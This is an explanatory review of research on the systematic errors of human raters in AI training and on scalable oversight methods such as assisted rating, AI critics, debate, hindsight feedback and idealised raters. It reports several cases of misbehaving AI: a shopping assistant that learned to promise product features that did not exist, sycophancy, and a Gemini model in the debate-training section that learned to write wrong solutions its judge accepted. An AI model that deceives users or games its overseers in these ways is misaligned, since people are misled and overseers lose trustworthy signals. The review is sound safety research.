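In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added controls for emojis and emotional tone to a chatbot ranking. The experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the number of emojis made almost no difference after controlling for tone.

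Voters may favor a style without making an error, as with length in rating datasets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality, in which case the adjustment removes credit for some real quality along with the bias. Style also affected votes differently in AI search than in ordinary chat, and LMArena turned off the adjustment by default for search (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025).

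The Decoder reported that controlling for length and formatting moved the experimental Llama 4 only from second place to fifth. The released version ranked far lower, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the gain from tuning. The rest might come from better conversation, or from appealing features that the adjustment did not measure, such as the cheerful tone that Chen and colleagues examined. Meta did not publish enough detail about its tuning method to distinguish between these explanations.

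Votes alone also cannot show whether the experimental version was less accurate. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Arena began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as preference, which can show where popular models are less accurate. Later that month, Arena introduced automatic rankings from reward models trained on its users' votes. Those rankings could reproduce voters' biases without any new votes.

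### Ratings in current products

It is hard to tell from outside how much leading developers still rely on human ratings. In May 2025, OpenAI listed whether users like a response as one of several considerations, including correctness and safety. It planned to keep using feedback but change how it did so. That description may no longer apply to the models it released in 2026.

People's preferences are still in demand. By June 2026, Arena (2026) had collected more than 82 million votes and reported annualised revenue of $100 million. Companies can use such votes to evaluate models without training on them, so these figures do not measure how much training relies on ratings.

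In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging or moralising. Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy from one model to the next, but the improvement may not be due to less biased ratings, because developers can also change the other rewards, the training examples or the instructions that a model receives in use.

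## Trials of raters given more help or information

Statistical corrections adjust existing ratings. Developers can also try to improve raters' judgements by giving them more time, expertise, tools, help from AI or knowledge of how an answer turned out. An informed rater is still a real person, so researchers can measure how many errors the extra help removes.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

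*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers from an AI assistant that knew more than they did but often made mistakes. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. One group answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, a test of specialist knowledge. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story. Both groups could chat freely with the assistant, a 52-billion-parameter model.

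| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. But each human result combines only four people, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person from each group who had outperformed the model unaided, because the test needed people who knew less than the model. This exclusion makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails to help. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since the group's combined answers to exam questions were wrong 19% of the time even at the highest possible confidence.

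Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found a simpler explanation for the exam results. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. If cross-examining the model had exposed its mistakes, longer conversations should have helped. However, people probably ask more about harder questions, so these figures don't show that the conversations were useless.

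A rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could have been enough. People who score 57.2% on four-option questions may know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. Suppose they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right 57.2% of the time, as it was with a plain prompt. They would score 75.6%, almost exactly the participants' score. The close match is partly luck, since the model was probably less accurate on questions people found hard, and participants may have got better answers from it than a plain prompt did.

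The story questions provide better evidence that people can check a model. Participants could not have known the answers in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on these questions. Some participants asked the assistant for quotations and then looked for them in the text. This method works when a document contains the answer, but raters often don't have one.

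### Why deference is the baseline

If a model is right 75% of the time, anyone can reach 75% accuracy by accepting everything it says. A rater who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can outscore both the model and an unaided person, without catching any mistake they would have missed alone. As models improve, more of their remaining mistakes fall outside what raters know, and on those questions a rater using this strategy accepts every wrong answer, a false positive rate of 100%. Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that tests of oversight should compare raters' results with those from simply deferring to the model.

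Accuracy is an incomplete measure of a training signal, though. Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time. A rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but a reward model can't learn to tell right answers from wrong ones from those ratings. A second rater who accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones is correct only 86% of the time, but their ratings favour right answers and so would be useful in training.

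Developers can also rely on a separate AI model to rate the answers. Its ratings vary between answers, so they provide a training signal. Human raters justify their cost only if they improve on the model's ratings.

### Twenty minutes of research

In a pilot study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people chat with GPT-3.5 about difficult two-option questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but the people who chatted with it were right only 69%. Those who also saw its arguments for both options scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

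Their main trial gave people more time and access to the web. It involved 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants stated their initial confidence, read GPT-4's answer, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always (it was actually right 75% of the time). GPT-4 also gave half of them questions to investigate when checking its answer.

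Participants were right 73% of the time with the guidance and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than someone would have by accepting every answer. The guidance was mediocre. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Research also increased participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Evidence that people weigh correctly should not be expected to raise their average confidence in wrong answers. For example, if an answer has a 75% chance of being right and research would expose a wrong answer 20% of the time, confidence should rise to 79% when the research finds no problem and fall to zero when it exposes an error. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to 63%. The trial had only 12 wrong answers, so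 misleading search results on a few questions could have affected the average, but participants' comments suggest that they gave weak support too much weight. One person who could not settle a legal question reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

The research had some value, since participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But they didn't discount its wrong answers enough to do better than if they had always accepted its answer.

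### Critics that look for bugs

Raters may miss a mistake that becomes obvious once someone points it out. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI, called CriticGPT, to find problems in code written by ChatGPT:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one.
2. They rated several critiques of the altered code.
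3. OpenAI used their ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could distinguish a critique that found one from a critique that only sounded convincing.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

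CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms and trivial complaints than people did. When it wrote longer critiques, it found more real bugs but also invented more. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, so they helped mainly by removing bad criticisms.

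False alarms matter more when real bugs are rare. If 10% of programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags 90% of those but also 20% of sound programs, only a third of the programs it flags have one. A rater who believes every warning will mark down two sound programs for each faulty one. If the false alarms mostly affect one style of programming, the reward model may learn to penalise that style. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones.

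They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters judged "flawless" answers similarly poor only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the difference does not measure how much a critique improves a rater's judgement of the same answer. Some raters may also have accepted critiques that were wrong.

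### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. During training, the winner would receive the reward. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so the best way to win is to argue for the truth.

In trials by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), debaters could quote from a story that the judge could not read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to other tasks, with weak AI models as judges. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered directly. Some of the benefit in the earlier trials may therefore have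 come from the quotations rather than from the debaters arguing against each other.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that all three studies compared debate with consultancy, in which an adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy easy to beat. Suppose an adviser convinces the judge 90% of the time when defending the right answer and 60% of the time when defending the wrong one. If each case comes up half the time, the judge is right 65% of the time, and a debate that produces 80% accuracy looks like a clear success. But an adviser model that chooses which answer to defend might choose the right one 90% of the time. The same judge would then be right 85% of the time, and someone who simply believed the model would be right 90% of the time, so both would be more accurate than the debate.

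In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI judges and the harder baseline, *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for its own answer. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

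*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as judges of debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 participants, divided among five versions of the experiment, answered two-option questions about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments. Individual accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser, who defended each side equally often. The final scores represent 53 of 92 people and 39 of 80, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Accuracy after debate was higher when several people's answers were combined in a vote weighted by confidence, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

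Debate therefore corrected some people's mistakes, but people would have been much more accurate if they had asked one of the commercial AI models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges and believed its answer. Those models answered about 84 to 93% of the questions correctly without reading any debate.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. The closest result is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind did better than they would have by simply accepting an AI rater's judgments. The AI rater, which could search the web, judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users was accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

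The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed on a verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for only these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, they were right about 84.5% of the time, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

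The form of assistance made a large difference. Raters shown the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did better when the fact-checker was right but worse when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% without help.

The final figure of 91.3% may be a little high. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, and people from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. The fact-checker was also separate from the model that wrote the sentences, whereas in open consultancy a model defends its own answer. Still, this is good evidence that people can improve on an AI rater that is more accurate than they are when they judge the right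 cases and see evidence they can check.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results from a broader test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual claims, deceptive replies and unsafe plans by AI agents. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The panels and the model often made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

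In practice, it was hard to know whether to believe the human or the AI answer. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between them, across 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures. Even when the best rule for each combination was picked after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

People who received assistance also made errors more like the model's. When Sonnet was wrong, unassisted panels were right 36.7% of the time, but panels that had seen three candidate answers from a Sonnet model were right only 20.6% of the time. The pattern was similar when a Gemini model instead divided tasks into parts and filled in most of the answers. Overall accuracy barely changed because assisted people did better on items the models got right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that assistance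 caused the differences. If it did, it would make human ratings less useful on the items where a developer needs them to correct the model.

### Seeing the consequences

In 2025, Liang and colleagues, whose shopping assistant had learned to promise features its products lacked, proposed *hindsight feedback*. With this method, raters evaluate advice after seeing its real or simulated consequences, which may help them judge it better.

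Suppose a customer wants a high-resolution screen. An assistant that falsely promises one might get five stars at purchase, while an honest assistant gets three. Once the customer opens the box, the false promise might get one star and the honest answer four. The ratings change because the customer can now see something that was hidden before, not because the customer has become more expert or less biased. White lines in the scene helped in the same way by showing that the robot's hand was empty.

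Showing raters the consequences of a model's advice helps only if those consequences extend far enough into the future. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, risky choices always turned out well in the short term, so feedback given after the first good result rewarded bad advice. Simulated consequences can also repeat the model's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly assumes that a drug works, the simulated patient recovers and the rater approves the prescription.

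Comparisons based on a single outcome can create a new systematic error. For example, a gamble that wins $100 four times out of five and loses $1,000 the rest of the time loses $120 on average. But 80% of raters see it win, and they prefer advice to take it over advice to do nothing. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the advice to gamble about 1.4 points higher, because a comparison records which outcome was better but not by how much. To avoid this error, raters would need to see the full range of likely outcomes, or score how good or bad each one was.

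### Practice, time and expertise

Training may help a rater who lacks specialist knowledge, or a developer can hire an expert. On the exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used, unaided participants scored 33 points below the estimate for experts, and participants using the assistant closed just over half of that gap. On the story questions, the higher benchmark of 93.5% came from people who had no time limit, so much of the difference may be due to time rather than expertise.

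Giving raters more time does not always help, as the trial with 20 minutes of online research showed, and it means they judge fewer responses. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether more time to reflect would help or hurt alignment, given the resulting loss of training data.

Raters with more practice were more accurate in the fact-checking experiments. Unassisted individual raters from the same pool were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in the third. By the third round, showing raters evidence no longer helped, and showing them the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues therefore call the combination of people and AI a "moving target". A developer who finds that assistance helps new raters should test it again once those raters are experienced.

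Raters with general experience may also lack the expertise to judge a particular answer. The programmers who reviewed ChatGPT's code had worked with Python for years but sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

Expert judgements can also help show whether raters reject answers for good reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most oversight experiments only check whether the judge's verdict was correct. A rater might reject a faulty program because it looks unusual and never notice the bug. That verdict would be right, but the rater would also reject a sound program that looked unusual. Their collection of solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban includes errors that experts have identified, so researchers can test whether judges find them.

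### Training on better ratings

None of these trials with human judges trained a policy on the improved ratings. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would compare policies trained on ratings made with and without critiques, but would be too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. That assumption is uncertain because the trials measure how well raters judge responses from a policy that has not adapted to the assistance. Once a policy trains on the assisted ratings, it may produce more of the errors that the assistance fails to reveal.

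*RLTHF* (2025) did train policies on a mixture of human and AI judgements, with AI labels for most of the data and targeted human annotations for 6 to 7% of it. These policies did better than policies trained only on AI labels or only on human labels. This result supports sending people the cases where they are most needed, as in the fact-checking study, but the experiment did not test giving raters more help. Another AI model judged the results, so the improvement could partly reflect that model's preferences.

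The best evidence on training with debate also comes from AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. Without a critic, reward rose while accuracy eventually fell, because the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and received more reward when it persuaded the judge to reject them.

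With debate, accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The judge also remained better at recognising wrong solutions as training continued, which a test on a fixed set of responses could not have shown.

In early experiments, the critic still won nearly every time by writing longer and longer objections, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they note that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error. They could detect the judge's bias because they had the correct answers for comparison. Without an answer key, people might take a high rejection rate as evidence that the critic was doing its job.

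## Arguments about idealised raters

Even well-equipped raters have limited time and knowledge, and they keep some of their biases. An idealised rater is a hypothetical person who has full information, reasons better than real raters or reflects for much longer. A rater with full information would make no factual mistakes, so training on their verdicts would remove a large source of systematic error. But developers must first decide which hypothetical person to use, then predict that person's verdicts from what real people say and do.

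### Who the idealised rater is

The idea comes from moral philosophy. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives a full-information account, on which a person's good is roughly what they would want themselves to seek if they knew everything relevant. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated without realising it, and milk would make him worse. "Lonnie-Plus" is the same man with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in choosing means to his ends. Lonnie's good is what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, in this case clear fluids.

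Railton offers a definition but no method for computing it. Predicting Lonnie-Plus's verdict from Lonnie's choices would face the problem Christiano describes, that an accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes. However, Railton also holds that facts about Lonnie's body make clear fluids good for him, and that these facts explain Lonnie-Plus's verdict, not the other way round. A developer can therefore sometimes study the facts directly instead of modelling the hypothetical person. In Railton's example, another traveller, Tad, drinks clear fluids and recovers while Lonnie stays listless, and anyone can observe the difference.

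Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended idealisation from one person to all of humanity, as a goal for a superintelligent AI rather than a way to rate responses. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together, wherever those wishes agree. In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would grant his request without helping him.

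An AI system would have to estimate this from detailed models of people's minds. Yudkowsky expected some estimates to be unreliable and named three warning signs. *Spread* means the person's future wishes are unpredictable, *muddle* means they contradict each other, and *distance* measures how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. When spread and muddle are too high, the AI should consult a programmer, pause or shut down rather than guess. It should also require more certainty and agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to heed a warning against one.

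Paul Christiano's proposals are closer to RLHF because a real person does the judging. In a 2014 proposal, an AI system takes whichever action a person would rate highest after considering it at length. A developer could approximate this by collecting some long deliberations and training a model to predict the results of others. In a 2016 proposal called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a person answers a question with help from a machine, which answers each sub-question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. This amounts to a tree of copies of one person. If each copy asks five sub-questions and the tree has six levels below the first person, it contains 19,531 copies.

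No copy in the tree knows more than the original person or needs to think for very long. Proponents hope that dividing the work makes up for this. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described iterated amplification, a way to approximate the tree, in 2018. It trains a model to imitate a person who can consult several copies of the current model, then repeats the process with the improved model.

A tree of copies handles random errors much better than systematic ones. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 sub-answers, and each is right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, all 100 are right only 37% of the time. Putting each sub-question to three copies and taking the majority answer raises this to 97% if the errors are random. But if 1% of sub-questions mislead the person being copied, all three copies give the same wrong answer, and the chance that all 100 are right stays at 37%.

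### Whether one person can judge every life

Philosophers have questioned whether the fully informed person is possible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. A description of a life may not convey what living it is like, so a judge may have to experience the lives being compared. Gwern's outline of the argument, *Against utilitarianism*, distinguishes two ways to do this. The judge might live the lives in sequence and remember them all, but then the later lives would differ from the ones the person would really have had. Someone who remembers careers in ten cities can't experience village life as a person who has never left the village does. Or the judge might forget each life before starting the next, but then verdicts from different times could conflict.

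Gwern objects that this argument requires a judge who never errs, a standard that no judge could meet under any moral theory. A judge who is sometimes wrong or undecided can still rank many lives. One reader of the outline gave the example of comparing a day spent with a good book to a day being beaten up by baboons.

Connie Rosati raised two more objections in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. One is that the idealised person's advice may have no authority over the real one. For example, someone who freely points out friends' faults may lack the empathy to notice their discomfort. Their idealised self would need that empathy to fully understand the situation, and might recommend tact, but the blunt person may not care about what moves their idealised self. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of their motivations,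 so a blunt person who hopes to become kinder already has a reason to listen.

Rosati's other objection is that the advisor may have no stable point of view. Fully appreciating a life of close attention to other people takes a different personality from fully appreciating a life of indifference to them. An advisor flexible enough to appreciate both might have no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either. Norlin responds that Rosati shows such an advisor is hard to imagine but doesn't prove it impossible. The objections also apply only to accounts that require *full* information, so an account based on everything a person is capable of knowing would avoid them.

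Most rating tasks require far less than full information. To judge whether muscle turns into fat, a rater needs only one fact about the body and doesn't have to compare lives. Sobel's and Rosati's objections matter more for advice on whether to have children or leave a religion, where the choice may change what the person cares about. In those cases, the objections are a reason to give a real person specific missing facts rather than try to simulate someone who knows everything.

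### Whether the order of reflection matters

Two people could start with the same values, learn the same things in a different order, and end up disagreeing. Railton hoped to avoid this by treating the process of becoming fully informed as a series of small changes in belief. In his example, Lonnie would stop wanting milk if he learned what it would do to him, and many such steps might turn him into Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self. But this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which Railton admitted was "a big 'if'".

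The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a hypothetical novel that turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose there is also an essay that would make an altruist immune to the novel but would not convince an egoist. An altruist who reads both will remain an altruist if they read the essay first, but become an egoist if they read the novel first. What this person would want with full information therefore depends on the order in which they receive it.

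Researchers can control for order effects when the experience wears off. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, considers a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the tester lets them cleanse their palate, makes sure they are equally hungry for each flavour and varies the order of tasting. A change of values doesn't wear off as a taste does, so researchers can't test both reading orders on the same person. They can instead assign the orders to different people at random and compare the groups' conclusions.

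### Which tendencies are errors and which are values

In the earlier case, some raters of medical advice favoured taking a drug over waiting, although patients recovered faster by waiting. If the raters changed their minds when told this, that would show they had made a factual error. But some might still choose the drug because doing something makes them feel less helpless. That preference could be a bias to correct or a value to respect, and more data on recovery times would not settle which it is.

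The philosopher David Enoch argues that this is a general problem for theories in which a person's desires *make* things good for them. He compares idealising desires to improving a watch, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, its reading could never be wrong and there would be no such reason to improve it. Sobel replies that there is another reason to idealise desires, because people should know what an option would be like when they choose it. That justifies giving raters information. It gives less support to removing their impatience, loyalty or fear, which may remain even when they fully understand the options.

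One solution is to let people decide which of their own tendencies count. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself it is because Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes, partly because Fred would come to reject it.

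Carlsmith questions why a desire about one's desires should take priority over other desires, since both are desires. People may also be as torn about which kind of reflection to trust as they are about what they want. Asking their idealised selves to choose the method of idealisation is circular, and almost any method could win the approval of the self it produces. Someone brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips might believe the brainwashing had shown them what matters.

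The problem is worse when the idealised person is far from the real one. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself who has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in patterns. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe might understand something important, or he might have lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about, and Carlsmith doubts that any fact settles which.

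Carlsmith allows that idealisation may still be useful. Many methods of idealising a person might converge on similar values, and even if they don't, few of that person's possible idealised selves would want to maximise the amount of helium. Such agreement may be enough for a developer to rule out some responses, but it is less likely to settle how much honesty to give up for kindness when someone asks about a poem they wrote for a dying parent.

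### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, who co-invented debate, accepts in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) that judges make systematic errors, and asks which arguments could hold despite them. In another post, he describes debate and amplification as shortcuts for evaluating a huge computation made up of many human judgements. If those judgements are systematically biased, the full computation may be unsafe, in which case even a perfect shortcut to its result would not help.

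Irving's proposal starts from an assumption about how often the judge is wrong. Let μ be a distribution of questions. The judge gives wrong answers to at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ, but nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule *R* that marks some questions, with *R*(*x*) = 1 if question *x* is marked, subject to the limit

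$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(R(x)=1\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.

If Alice can defend a false claim only because the judge is wrong about certain questions, Bob can mark those questions and supply the right answers. His quota is large enough by assumption. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice therefore wins only if her argument would hold under *any* set of errors within the limit. However, Bob can also overturn correct answers, so Alice will fail to establish some true claims.

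Suppose μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on ten of them. Alice claims that a drug is safe and asks the judge to assess 15 separate studies, with the majority deciding. Even if the judge sides with her on all 15, Bob needs to overturn only eight answers to win. If she has 25 studies, he would need to overturn 13, which is more than the ten he is allowed, so he cannot defeat her argument.

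Bob can't write down a rule covering every question, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of him, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff considers each question separately, restarting from the same state each time so that he can't adapt his answers as the debate unfolds. The developer checks the limit by giving Cliff a random sample of questions from μ. If he rejects none of 3,000, the developer can be 95% confident that he rejects fewer than 0.1% overall. But Cliff would need to plan for a great many questions in advance, and Irving is unsure how much of the guarantee would hold for debaters with limited ability.

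### Which questions the error rate covers

The assumption depends heavily on the choice of μ, the distribution of questions. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally encounter from the questions trained debaters ask, which may be very different. If judges get 1% of ordinary questions wrong, and training makes the questions they get wrong 50 times as common, they will get half of the debaters' questions wrong. RLHF has the same problem when a policy learns to produce responses that raters misjudge.

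A developer can observe which questions the debaters ask, but may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. The claim that judges are rarely wrong is an assumption for both kinds of question. Evidence that judges are accurate on ordinary questions would not show that they are accurate on the questions that arise in debate.

In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the important questions have no known answers. Irving suggested that, for some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time could give more accurate answers, and that comparing these with the judge's answers would help to estimate ε. This requires knowing μ, which Irving called hard. The comparison would also underestimate ε if the team shared the judge's biases.

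Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The resulting ε depends on how much caution the system can tolerate while remaining useful, not on how often the judge is wrong. If the judge errs on 2% of questions but the system becomes useless once ε exceeds 1%, the developer will choose an ε no higher than 1%, which is too low to cover all the judge's errors. Irving acknowledged that this option "isn't amazing".

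Wei Dai also doubted that many useful arguments could survive Bob's interventions. In his analogy, the judge is an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to that program, so Bob can overturn every relevant answer. Alice then wins only if she could have proved her claim without the oracle.

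Irving's reply did not address the analogy. The analogy points to a difficulty in choosing μ. Suppose μ covers 10,000 debates on unrelated topics, each with 25 different questions. Each debate then contains 0.01% of the questions. If ε is 0.1%, Bob can overturn every answer in the current debate, and Alice always loses. Measuring ε only against questions on the current topic would restore Alice's chances, but the developer would have to assume that judges are rarely wrong about that topic, which is much less plausible when people share a misconception about it.

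### Evidence that fails together

Judges can also reach a wrong conclusion without misjudging any single piece of evidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) examines this problem in plans to have AI agents do AI safety research. Each generation of agents would help people estimate, from a large body of research, whether the next is safe to deploy.

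Suppose ten papers each report that the same new model passed a safety test that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model would pass all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before testing, ten passes would reduce the probability that it is dangerous to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten tests use the same method, and there is a 10% chance that the method can't detect this kind of danger at all. A dangerous model then has about a 10% chance of passing every test, and the probability that a model that passes them all is dangerous is about 9%, roughly 90 times as high as before. Another hundred tests of the same kind would barely reduce either probability. Every paper could be accurate about its own results, and a careful reviewer who checked the papers one at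 a time would find nothing wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods don't yet have a good way to handle this. These methods break a claim into parts that a person can judge, usually on the assumption that the parts are easy to recombine. In safety research, the parts are probabilities that may depend on each other in complicated ways. Irving's protocol could help if the debate included an explicit question about whether the shared method works, because Bob could overturn that one answer, but it would not help if neither debater recognised the shared assumption.

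They also expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than errors in human research, partly because training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In many fields, later experiments would expose such mistakes, but here people might discover them only after a dangerous system was in use.

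### Tests for an improved rater

Ratings from an improved rater would solve the problem only if training on them reliably made responses better. Listing the rater's advantages, such as more time or complete information, doesn't show that it would. The difficulties above suggest six tests, the last two of which apply only to idealised raters.

An improved rater should be *accurate on questions with known answers*, including those that mislead most people. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that scientists solved after the model's training cutoff. Raters could read two AI-written predictions of an experiment's outcome and choose the better one, and researchers would compare their choices with the actual result. Researchers should score surprising results separately, because raters could get many of these wrong and still have a good average.

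The rater must also have *an advantage over deference* to the AI model, meaning that the rater's changes must produce more correct answers than accepting the model's answers would. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 two-option questions correctly, and raters overturn 60 of its answers. If 40 of those answers were wrong and 20 were right, the total rises to 920. If 20 were wrong and 40 were right, it falls to 880, and the developer would have done better without the raters. Systems meant to predict a person's considered judgement need this test too, because the model might be presenting its own opinion as the person's.

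*Errors must stay rare when a policy optimises against the rater.* A low false positive rate on ordinary responses is not enough. Suppose a rater accepts only 5% of wrong answers, and its errors are independent. If a developer samples 16 different wrong answers to a question that the policy can't answer correctly, the rater has a 56% chance of accepting at least one. Training could exploit the rater's errors more than sampling does, so researchers should repeat Wen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison with a policy trained on the improved rater's verdicts. *Can we trust the judge* describes a related test for weaknesses in debate, in which developers hold Alice fixed and train Bob to find flaws that a human judge might miss.

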